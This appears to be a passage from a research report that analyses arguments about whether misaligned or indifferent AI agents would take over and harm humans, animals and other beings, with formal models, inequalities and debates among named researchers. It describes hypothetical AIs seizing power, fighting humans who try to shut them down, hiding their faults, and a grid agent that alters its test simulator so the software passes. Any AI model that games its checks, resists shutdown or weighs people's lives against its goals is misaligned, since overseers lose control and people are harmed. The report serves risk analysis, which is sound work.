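| 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

From 3 to 5, the agent makes the valley better off overall, so a short trial would look like a success. The last step is the most wasteful, because the people gain about 0.14 in total while the animals lose their remaining 2. An agent whose goal was met at 7 would not take that step.

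A little concern for the animals changes the result. If the agent gives them a tenth of the weight it gives people, the trout and otters end at about 0.7 each. With half the weight, they end at about 3.2 each and the total is 19.0, not far below the best possible. In the small Bit Universe case, any weight below 0.5 leaves the inhabitants with nothing. The cases differ because energy from a burned bit is worth the same to the agent however many it has already burned, whereas people in the valley give up almost nothing by leaving the animals a little welfare. It's hard to know which case is closer to reality. If a powerful agent gives up very little by keeping a being alive, slight concern could be enough to save it.

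The losses can be much larger than in this example, where they stop at 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

Including every population in the goal would not guarantee their safety. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objected that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people want. Cross and colleagues therefore studied proxies that count every attribute but make the wrong trade-offs. In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer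 satisfaction. Under some trade-offs between the two, it serves as many meals as possible and gives up on satisfaction altogether. In general, if some efficient state (one where no attribute can be raised without lowering another) is very bad by human standards, then some proxy that counts every attribute leads straight to it. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, and they do not estimate how often training would produce one.

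A goal that omits a being does not always harm it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of ways in which AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, makes the general point that a proxy's effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that each attribute uses up part of the budget. But if a town drinks untreated water from a river, an agent that looks after the town has to keep the river clean, which also benefits the trout, even though the agent's goal omits them. The trout lose this protection once treating the water becomes cheaper than keeping the river clean.

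Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The robot could hold the omitted attributes constant, or the person could keep revising the proxy as the world changes. Each can make the person better off under suitable conditions, and the two together can reach the best state by the person's standards. But a population that the person doesn't care about is not among the attributes, so neither remedy is designed to help it.

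### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information a designer would have to supply to make a goal safe. They consider goals that reward outcomes, however the agent brings them about. A true reward function represents what the designer wants, and the agent is given a proxy for it. The agent knows its surroundings well and follows the policy that scores best on the proxy.

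Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The first is the best outcome the designer can expect from an agent whose behaviour reflects no information about its surroundings or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, so the designer keeps more or less what they had before. The second is the best outcome the designer can expect from a very capable agent whose reward function has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. Such an agent rearranges the world for some arbitrary purpose. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be far worse than a robot lying on the floor, so on their account the danger comes from the agent's competence. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two reference points.

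They illustrate this with an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes. A designer who foresaw this could rule it out, but there are too many other possible failures to list in advance.

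Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information that the proxy must contain if performance is to stay above the threshold:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\right)$$

The left side is how many bits of information the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $p$ is a capable agent's chance of bringing about an outcome if it tries, for the outcome where that chance is highest. $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when an agent optimises an unrelated goal. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two coins are when its two arguments are their chances of landing heads.

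Roughly speaking, $D$ reflects the number of bits it takes to specify one safe outcome, and $1/p$ is the number of safe outcomes that the designer has to specify. The designer needs more than one because the agent may be unable to attain the first and then needs another. For a coding agent, an outcome is a long record of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes, and therefore millions or billions of terabytes.

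That figure depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the value for an unrelated goal is 0.01, and the chance of attaining any given outcome is one in a million. Then $D$ is about 2.3 bits, and the lower limit is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. For $D$ alone to reach a terabyte, the value for an unrelated goal would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. It may be that small if almost every way of arranging the world is worthless to the designer, but that is an assumption about the world, which the theorem does not establish.

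The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is implausible when outcomes differ by a single log entry. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and not at all between groups. They argue that the designer might still have to pick out millions or billions of groups. Neither version covers an agent that keeps learning what the designer wants.

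They also prove that a weaker agent can do better. Under a mild condition, an agent kept close to harmless default behaviour can leave the designer better off than before, even if its proxy contains very little information.

### Whose catastrophe it is

These theorems measure an agent's performance only by what its designer wants. If the designer cares about a town's water supply and not at all about fish, an agent that fills a reservoir, supplies the town and kills every trout in the river has performed well. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. In these theorems, "for whom" always means the designer, so the trout count only if the designer cares about them.

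The definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* has the same limit, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, but it is easy to adapt. It compares the agent's performance with two values. The baseline is what the designer would get if nobody deployed the agent. The "orthogonal" value is what the designer would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as the world taking on a random arrangement at every step. Performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. In one worked example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has fallen halfway.

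Marklund and colleagues illustrate the drop with Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. A player might spend a long time building a city, which a random arrangement of blocks would almost never contain. But they point out that a being can fit its surroundings without having built them. Humans, for example, evolved to need the oxygen that Earth already had.

The same is true of trout, which need cold running water. If we replace the designer's preferences with a trout's, the baseline is a flowing river, and the orthogonal value is the value to the trout of a valley whose rock, water and soil could be arranged in any way. An agent whose goal contains no information about trout will keep the river flowing only if it has some other reason to. The strongest ground for extending the argument to non-human beings seems to be that most living things depend on a tiny fraction of the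 conditions an agent could create, and they cannot tell the agent which ones.

### Three ways of being indifferent to a trout

An agent might not represent the trout at all, might represent them only as objects, or might understand what they want and give it no weight. The agent has an incentive to build the dam in each case, but the danger to the trout varies.

If the agent's model of the valley contains no fish, the "cheap lunch" theorems still apply, because they concern the valley's states and resources, not its inhabitants. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent knows exactly what its actions will yield, so any being missing from its model must not affect the yield. That is roughly true of trout, but it wouldn't be true of beavers that undermined the dam, and an agent whose model omitted beavers might build in the wrong place.

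An agent that represents the trout as objects that clog its turbines has a further reason to act against them. It might fit a screen or poison the river, whichever is easier. It might also use living things as fuel, if collecting them is worth the effort. This is probably the worst of the three positions for an animal, since the agent can target it but doesn't know enough to find a gentler way of moving it.

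If the agent understands what trout want but gives it no weight, it still has the same reason to take the river. It could use its understanding to help the trout, by laying clean gravel upstream to draw them away from the turbines, or to hurt them, by baiting a net. It could also negotiate with the townspeople, but not with the trout, which can't make it an offer. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent negotiates for as long as trade gets it more than force would.

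The inference from humans to other beings seems sound as far as incentives go. The main difference is how likely each being is to face an indifferent agent. Designers will at least try to make agents give humans some weight, but they may never consider trout, or a digital mind that runs on processors the agent could use. If so, the argument applies more strongly to non-humans than to the humans it was written about, although how animals and digital minds would fare also depends on many other things.

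### What the argument needs

Everything above assumes an agent that optimises without limit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no real system can find the best plan in any realistic environment. They claim only that a powerful system that came close to maximising would very likely strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. Designers could also avoid building maximisers. Cross and colleagues favour research on designs such as the quantilizer, which picks from a top proportion of actions rather than always taking the best one. In the valley, a quantilizer might stop well before the last wasteful step.

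The agent and the beings must also depend on the same resources, and extra resources must be useful to the agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* accepts that money, energy and computing power plausibly help with most ends, but warns that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to say they help with every end. But the model of separate regions understates the danger in one respect, because real regions affect each other. A dam in the upper valley affects trout many miles downstream, even if the agent takes nothing from the stretch where they live.

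The last requirement is that stripping a region yields more resources than it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject some writers' argument that powerful agents would leave the Earth alone because space holds so much more. An agent can take both, they reply, so the Earth is safe only if stripping it wouldn't yield a net gain. They put the sunlight on a square metre of land at around 10 million joules a day, and the chemical energy in the living matter on an average square metre at around 100 million joules. On those figures, the living matter holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An agent with plans for the next century would want the land much more than anything living on it, and it could cover a forest with solar panels even if it had no use for the trees or animals.

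These figures estimate what the agent would gain, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not estimate the resources it would use in the process. They only observe how easily humans have extracted a surplus from the same land. In a forest, the agent would mostly need machinery. Where people live, it would also have to deal with their efforts to stop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that trading with humans could be the easiest way to get resources from them, unless the machine is much more powerful than all of humanity.

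## The case that an agent treats beings according to their strength and usefulness

The system planning to dam the river could drive the townspeople out of the valley or pay them to leave. If its goal gives them no weight, the choice depends on how much they could harm it in a fight or help it in peacetime. People who take this view can accept that an indifferent agent has a reason to strip a region of its resources, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved for their model. They ask how strong that reason is and what it has to outweigh. Most have written only about humans, but the same reasoning can be applied to trout, with different results.

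### Six considerations

An agent gains from removing a being whose body, land, water or energy it can use. It gains more if the being is a threat, for instance if it could sabotage the agent's dam. The agent also no longer has to adjust its plans so that the being can go on living there, such as by building more slowly or keeping the air breathable.

Against this, the agent loses any work or trade that the being would have provided. It has to pay the cost of acting, which includes the risk of losing a fight. And if its goal gives the being any weight, harming the being lowers the agent's own score. So the agent does better by removing the being when

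$$R + T + S > L + A + W,$$

where $R$ is the resources gained, $T$ the threat removed, $S$ the cost of sparing, $L$ the labour and trade lost, $A$ the cost of acting and $W$ the weight the agent gives to the being's fate.

In the town example, with invented numbers, the system would gain 20 theorems from the valley's land and water, 5 from ending the risk of sabotage, and 10 from not having to work around the town, for a total of 35. It would lose 15 because the townspeople maintain the turbines, and another 25 in driving them out, for a total of 40. The system therefore leaves the town alone even if $W$ is zero. If robots take over the maintenance, the loss falls to 25, and the town is safe only if $W$ is at least 10.

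The trout do no work and pose no threat, and the system can kill them just by building the dam it already wants. If the water they need is worth 20 to the system, they are safe only if $W$ is at least 20. In this example, the system must care twice as much about the trout as about the town for both to be safe, although only the town might attack. A being's strength gives an agent a reason to attack it but also increases what the agent would lose by attacking, and which effect is larger depends on the case.

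### What an AI would gain by killing humans

In April 2023 Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that several of these considerations could lead an AI to kill humans. An AI could use the energy in living things. It could also kill them indirectly by enclosing the Sun in a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, which would freeze the Earth. Humans would also pose an unusual threat. They might be no match for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but people who have just built one could build another. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them all closely enough to prevent that.

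Soares expects trade to give humans little protection. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and he expects an AI to take humans apart once it can rearrange their matter into a better trading partner. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that cared about humans similarly would spare them, but Soares believes that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

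Christiano replied that the argument needed numbers. He guesses that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by harming humans, mostly by avoiding delay. An AI industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. The energy from burning the biosphere would be negligible by comparison. The threat from humans would also be negligible if the AI were very powerful. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion.

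If $R$, $T$ and $S$ are all that small, then almost any preference the AI has about humans living or dying, however slight, determines whether it kills them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

He still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. His main worry was conflict among AIs, because going a couple of days faster gains AIs as a group almost nothing but could win one of them a much larger share of everything. A weak AI might also kill many people during a takeover, to make its threats believable or because it had no gentler way to be sure of controlling them. On this account, humans may be in more danger from an AI that is only just strong enough to win than from an overwhelmingly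 strong one.

Soares answered that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but he expected it to alter them to suit itself. He said his essay concerned only an AI that was utterly indifferent. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, objected that even an indifferent AI could have small practical reasons to keep humans, including trade, science and uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react. He also thought guarding humans would take few resources, since several superintelligent police officers for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. If that is right, Soares's point about a rival superintelligence is much weaker once an AI is firmly in control, though it could still matter earlier.

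### Whether a low price is a reason to pay it

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates that an AI leaving a hole in a Dyson sphere for the Earth would give up about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the Sun's light, the fraction that the Earth intercepts. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He could spend the money on a cookie, but whether he spends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

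So Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about $W$ much more than about how much an AI would give up by sparing the Earth. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI wanted to keep humanity going, it wouldn't need a large solar system, since eight billion bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

He also considers an easygoing AI that stops after collecting a few gigawatts. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. One ambitious AI is enough to use up the sunlight. This is a good answer to the hope that all AIs will be modest, but it assumes the modest ones would not or could not stop the ambitious one.

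Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) discuss whether an AI might care slightly about humans in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page from the supplement to their book. They argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit the humans. An AI could also care about "free people getting what they want" in many ways. It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might count all life forms almost equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, but the last one shows that an AI's concern could benefit other beings even if it failed to benefit humans.

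*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that such AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. They might care a little themselves, or expect something in return from others who care. Those others could be aliens they meet later, or distant agents they can reason about but never contact, an arrangement known as acausal trade. There is then perhaps a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, are locked in an industrial race that none of them can risk slowing, or never act on such a low priority. The chance that a small motivation exists and is enough is therefore about 70%. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs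 that actively want to harm people, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die in such a takeover and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

Keeping humans alive takes fewer resources than keeping the Earth as it is. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very small motivation to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, killing animals such as trout, while the humans live on in a shelter.

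A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily give them a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and would have to give up one of them to preserve the Earth. If it sets aside a billionth of whatever it has for humans, it will give up that galaxy. If it instead chooses the best use of each galaxy, it will do so only if it prefers preserving the Earth to everything else it could do with a whole galaxy.

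Greenblatt replied that "slight caring" meant setting aside a share, and that people often care in this way. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Another commenter thought such a habit very unlikely to survive in an advanced mind. The Bit Universe, where a small weight saved nobody, and the valley, where a small weight kept some trout alive, differed in the same way. Nobody in the exchange has evidence of which pattern a superintelligence would follow. Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on human survival. Greenblatt also became somewhat less optimistic, giving a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, where the original post had given 25% for the death of a large fraction.

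### When takeover is neither easy nor certain

These estimates mostly concern an AI that has already won. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks when it would be rational for an AI to try. The answer depends on how much the AI values its best peaceful option, how much it values the world it would control after winning, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Roughly, it tries if

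$$p\,(V_{\text{win}} - I) + (1-p)\,V_{\text{fail}} > V_{\text{peace}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $I$ stands for its inhibitions, such as an aversion to lying or killing.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the AI, failing is worth 0, and the AI has no inhibitions. If its best peaceful option is worth 90, it gains from trying to win only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the peaceful option is worth 10, the chance only has to be above 10%. If the peaceful option is worth 90 and inhibitions subtract 20 from the value of trying, the AI never tries, because even certain victory is worth only 80.

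Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk doesn't need this arithmetic because it assumes that an AI could take over very easily, with near-certain success and by many routes. Then $p$ is close to 1, and the possibility of failure barely affects the calculation. Inhibitions hardly matter either, since an AI that won't lie can look for a route that involves no lying. Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has really made one paperclip depends on all of these assumptions. If the attempt carried even a 1% chance that someone would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, taking over would look like a poor plan.

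Whether an agent gains from fighting also depends on what it could win. It might like to rule a flourishing kingdom, but if it could take the kingdom only with nuclear weapons, it would be fighting for a wasteland. If it needs other AIs as allies, it will have to share whatever they win.

One reader of the essay accepted the framework but expected an AI to place almost no value on its best peaceful option, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. That value is probably the main thing to debate, because if it is near zero, a non-peaceful option can be worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed.

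Carlsmith thinks the incentives of weaker AIs deserve more attention, partly because such systems could help people prepare for stronger ones, but doesn't claim that they are harmless. An agent's uncertainty about success protects beings who can resist it, along with any others they choose to defend. This is much less reassuring for animals, because an agent can dam a river without taking over the world, and trout can't stop it.

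### Compromise and what it is worth

In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that even a very capable AI with alien goals would usually do better by compromising, because war is wasteful and the AI could lose everything if an attempt failed. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its services and buy an enormous number of them. Barnett also doubts that all AIs would unite against all humans, and expects mixed coalitions if there are wars at all. He adds that he doesn't share the values of most people on Earth, yet they have not violently disempowered him. An AI might also avoid people by building its computing centre in an empty valley. Greater capability makes both avoidance and attack easier, so it doesn't determine which the AI would choose.

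Another commenter answered that lawful behaviour can kill. AIs might lobby politicians to permit heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with factories until the seas boil. Barnett considered that close enough to violence for his argument to cover it. A milder case seems harder to dismiss. The system by the river could buy the valley at a price the townspeople gladly accept, obtain every permit and build its dam. The dam would kill the trout, which nobody had represented in the compromise.

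The parties may also fail to reach a deal that would suit them both. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies theories of why states fight and finds two of the usual causes especially likely here. One is poor information, since people find it hard to measure an AI's abilities or interpret its workings. The other is that promises are hard to believe, which is worst when one side is growing stronger and will later be able to break its word.

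Distrust alone can lead to conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which the human authorities either trust an AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace can be stable if the AI gains less from fighting than from cooperating. Otherwise, the humans have reason to strike first, and conflict is the only equilibrium. An AI that expects an attack has more to gain from fighting, so its fear of the humans can give it the incentive to fight that they fear.

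The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. He imagines a superintelligence that gives humans no weight and wants their zinc. If a government can punish theft, and finds punishing it less costly than putting up with it, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish, it can take everything at once or tax people moderately for ever. It prefers the tax when

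$$\delta\,(S_a - s_a) \ge S_a - T_a.$$

Here $S_a$ is what the AI gets by taking everything this year, $s_a$ is what it gets in each later year from people who no longer have much reason to produce, $T_a$ is the yearly tax, and $\delta$ is the value of next year's zinc relative to this year's. With $S_a = 100$, $s_a = 10$ and $T_a = 40$, the AI taxes if $\delta$ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI without a natural lifespan to be patient. Humans' ability to move to a rival AI's territory would also restrain it. Even an AI with only one chance to steal may pay people in advance if they would otherwise produce just enough zinc for themselves. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires both a short-sighted AI and humans who cannot punish it or escape. Designing AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, might therefore backfire.

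The tax works only while people produce more zinc than the AI could get without them. Suppose the AI could clear the land and mine 60 a year with its own machines. Then $s_a$ is 60, and taking everything is better for the AI, however patient it is. Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The AI might have more valuable things to do than mine zinc, and so gain by leaving the mining to people.

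Yudkowsky had already attacked this use of the principle. In his example, one country needs 26 hours to make the hot dogs and buns it wants, and a less productive neighbour needs 50. If they specialise and trade, they need 25 and 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist, so it doesn't show whether the stronger one would gain more by taking its neighbour's land. An AI can probably produce more from a patch of sunlight than the humans living under it can. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) similarly argues that the theory predicts mutual gains only under certain conditions, which an encounter with a superintelligence would probably not meet. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI systems to an invasive species, because companies design them to do what humans do and so to compete for the same niche.

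Even if the two sides settle, Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. People who would lose half of what they have in a conflict could rationally accept a deal in which they lose 40%. Both sides would be better off than if they had fought, but the people would be worse off than before the AI existed.

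In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans will agree to leave them better off than they were before AI only if

$$x_h < (1-\theta) + \gamma.$$

Here $x_h$ is the share of all resources that humans need to be as well off as before, $\theta$ is the fraction of its output the AI could produce without them, and $\gamma$ is the damage they could do if talks failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce. Suppose new technology makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of the total. If the AI could manage 80% of its output alone, their labour gives them enough leverage for such a deal to be possible. At 95% it doesn't, unless they could also destroy 5% of what the AI could produce. Even when such a deal is possible, an AI that bargains hard may offer them less. Competition weakens their position further, because the AI can play suppliers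 off against one another. People who control something the AI can't get elsewhere may do well while everyone else does badly.

Once the AI needs nobody and nobody can hurt it, humans can stay as well off as before only if it cares enough about them or can get everything it wants without using what they have. Mohseni measures that concern on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the AI cares only about human welfare. With $x_h$ at 0.1, an AI that gets one unit of its goal from all the world's resources must score at least 0.14 to leave humans as well off as before, and one that gets 100 units must score at least 0.94. These figures depend on the choice of units, but for an AI with insatiable goals the minimum score approaches 1 as its capability grows.

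This seems to contradict Christiano's view that a trace of kindness might be enough, partly because the two use different standards. Christiano asks whether humans survive, while Mohseni asks whether they are as well off as before. The rest of the gap comes from the earlier dispute about peaches and apples. Mohseni's AI weighs each unit of resources against its best alternative use, whereas Christiano imagines one that spends a small, fixed share of its wealth on others. Mohseni accepts that insatiable goals are an assumption, and that the requirement stays lower if human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability.

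### The same accounting for other beings

For wild animals, most terms of the inequality drop out, because they pose almost no threat and can neither fight back nor trade. This leaves roughly $R + S > W$, so their survival depends on whether the agent wants their habitat more than it cares about them. Trout might be safer than people if no one has a use for their stream, but if the agent wants to dam it, almost nothing counts against harming them.

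Usefulness can protect a population of farmed animals without protecting the individuals in it. Thompson's patient tax collector leaves people enough to keep producing. Similarly, an agent that wanted trout meat would leave enough fish to breed, but it would still kill each one for food. Even the population is protected only until the agent finds an easier source of protein or no longer wants any.

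Rival AIs are the most dangerous neighbours an agent could have and possibly the most valuable partners, so small differences in strength or trust could determine whether the agent fights them or allies with them. Beings the agent cannot reach are safe for now, whatever it thinks of them. If it later spreads to where they live, its treatment of them will also depend on their strength and usefulness.

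The table, which is this report's own, sets out these judgements. They are rough, and several would change with the agent's capability.

| Consideration | Humans | Rival AIs | Farmed animals | Wild animals | Beings out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources gained | Land, energy, factories | Computers, energy, factories | Pasture and feed crops | Rivers, forests, seabed | None |
| Threat removed | Shutdown, sabotage or a new rival AI | Large | Almost none | Almost none | None at present |
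| Labour or trade lost | Some, until machines do the work | Possibly large | Meat, milk and wool, while anyone wants them | Little, and they cannot bargain with it | None |
| Cost of acting | High for a weak agent, low for a very strong one | High | Low | Low | Prohibitive |
| Cost of sparing | Tiny share of long-run resources | Large if the rival keeps growing | Land and feed | More than sheltering humans, since the habitat has to survive | None |
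| Weight in the agent's goal | Some, if designers succeed | Depends on both goals | Little, unless designers think of them | Little, unless designers think of them | Probably none |

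## The case that the argument does not reach catastrophe

An agent that would gain from taking over a valley may still leave it alone, because it may want other things. Several philosophers think that writers on AI risk have given this possibility too little attention. These philosophers mostly accept that power is useful, but they deny that anyone has shown that AI systems would seek so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

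### Carlsmith's six premises

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad attacks an argument that Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, laid out in six premises. Each premise assumes the ones before it, and all of them concern the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would let them do.
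2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
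6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Even if each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be only about 12%.

Thorstad concentrates on the third and fourth premises because defenders of those premises rely on instrumental convergence. The last two premises hardly matter for the trout, since an agent can dam a river without disempowering humanity.

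### From useful power to total power

Thorstad separates three claims that he thinks people conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of getting what it wants, for many goals and in many situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them to such an extent that success would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the third claim, which is the strongest.

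Thorstad uses his own attitude to money to show how much the claims differ. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he does seek a monthly salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he doubts that this is only because they expect to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the people who live in them.

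Even the weakest claim may need more work than it usually gets. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's version requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether it means making the goal more likely to be achieved.

Carlsmith had already considered the objection that people don't seem especially hungry for power. He replied that most people wouldn't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People live among others with roughly equal abilities, under laws and social pressure, and many ways of getting power would violate their principles. Their restraint may therefore come as much from their circumstances as from their aims. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Thorstad, who imagines a robbery he could get away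 with and still turns it down.

Thorstad refrains from robbing people because he cares about them, but he has no such concern for his coffee beans. Even when an agent's goals restrain one another, they protect a being only if at least one of them concerns that being or something it depends on. Suppose the system by the river values theorems, the townspeople's welfare and obedience to the law. If it can buy the valley and build its dam legally, as in the earlier example, none of these goals gives it a reason to spare the trout.

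### How badly misaligned an agent would have to be

Thorstad also argues that a misaligned system need not be dangerous. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to take over the world. He thinks the argument needs something like one of the two much more serious faults described earlier: catastrophic underweighting, where the agent cares too little about human disempowerment, or rapid swamping, where it has too much to gain elsewhere.

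Suppose a system earns 1 point for each theorem it proves, and people would want it to count their permanent loss of power as −1,000. If taking over would let it prove 50 more theorems, a system with that penalty leaves people in charge, but one that counts the loss as only −10 takes over. Even a system with the full penalty takes over if doing so would let it prove 5,000 more theorems, because the extra points outweigh the penalty.

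People usually give three reasons to expect such faults. Designers may reward the wrong thing. A system may learn a goal that fits its training but makes it behave badly in other settings. And either mistake may be hard to detect, particularly if the system has a reason to hide it. Thorstad accepts that all of this happens to some degree. One agent that lost points for visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests, and it ignored the chests in places with plenty of keys. He objects that these are very simple systems, and that no known example comes close to the degree of failure required for the argument to work.

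To show how far newer systems have moved on, Thorstad uses an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad gave this goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused, on the grounds that its aim was to save lives without causing needless harm. He concludes that we can't assume a far more capable system would understand its instructions more crudely. In his 2024 paper, he uses the term "wise fool" problem for writers' habit of imagining agents that are clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp why doing so is wrong.

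Carlsmith agrees that future systems will probably understand what people want, since that would make them more capable. He thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. If training produced a system that cared only about bananas, it might understand good behaviour better than its designers do, and behave well as long as they gave it bananas. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that it understands and tends to give decent answers, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power. Thorstad recognises that understanding and motivation differ, but he thinks that those who expect the motivation to fail that badly have to argue for it.

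That argument may depend partly on how much an agent could gain. If an agent has an insatiable goal and can reach whole galaxies, many ordinary gains could together outweigh even a heavy penalty. Thorstad would presumably reply that designers can make the penalty grow too, or cap the value of the gains, and in 2024 he did suggest bounded goals as one simple fix.

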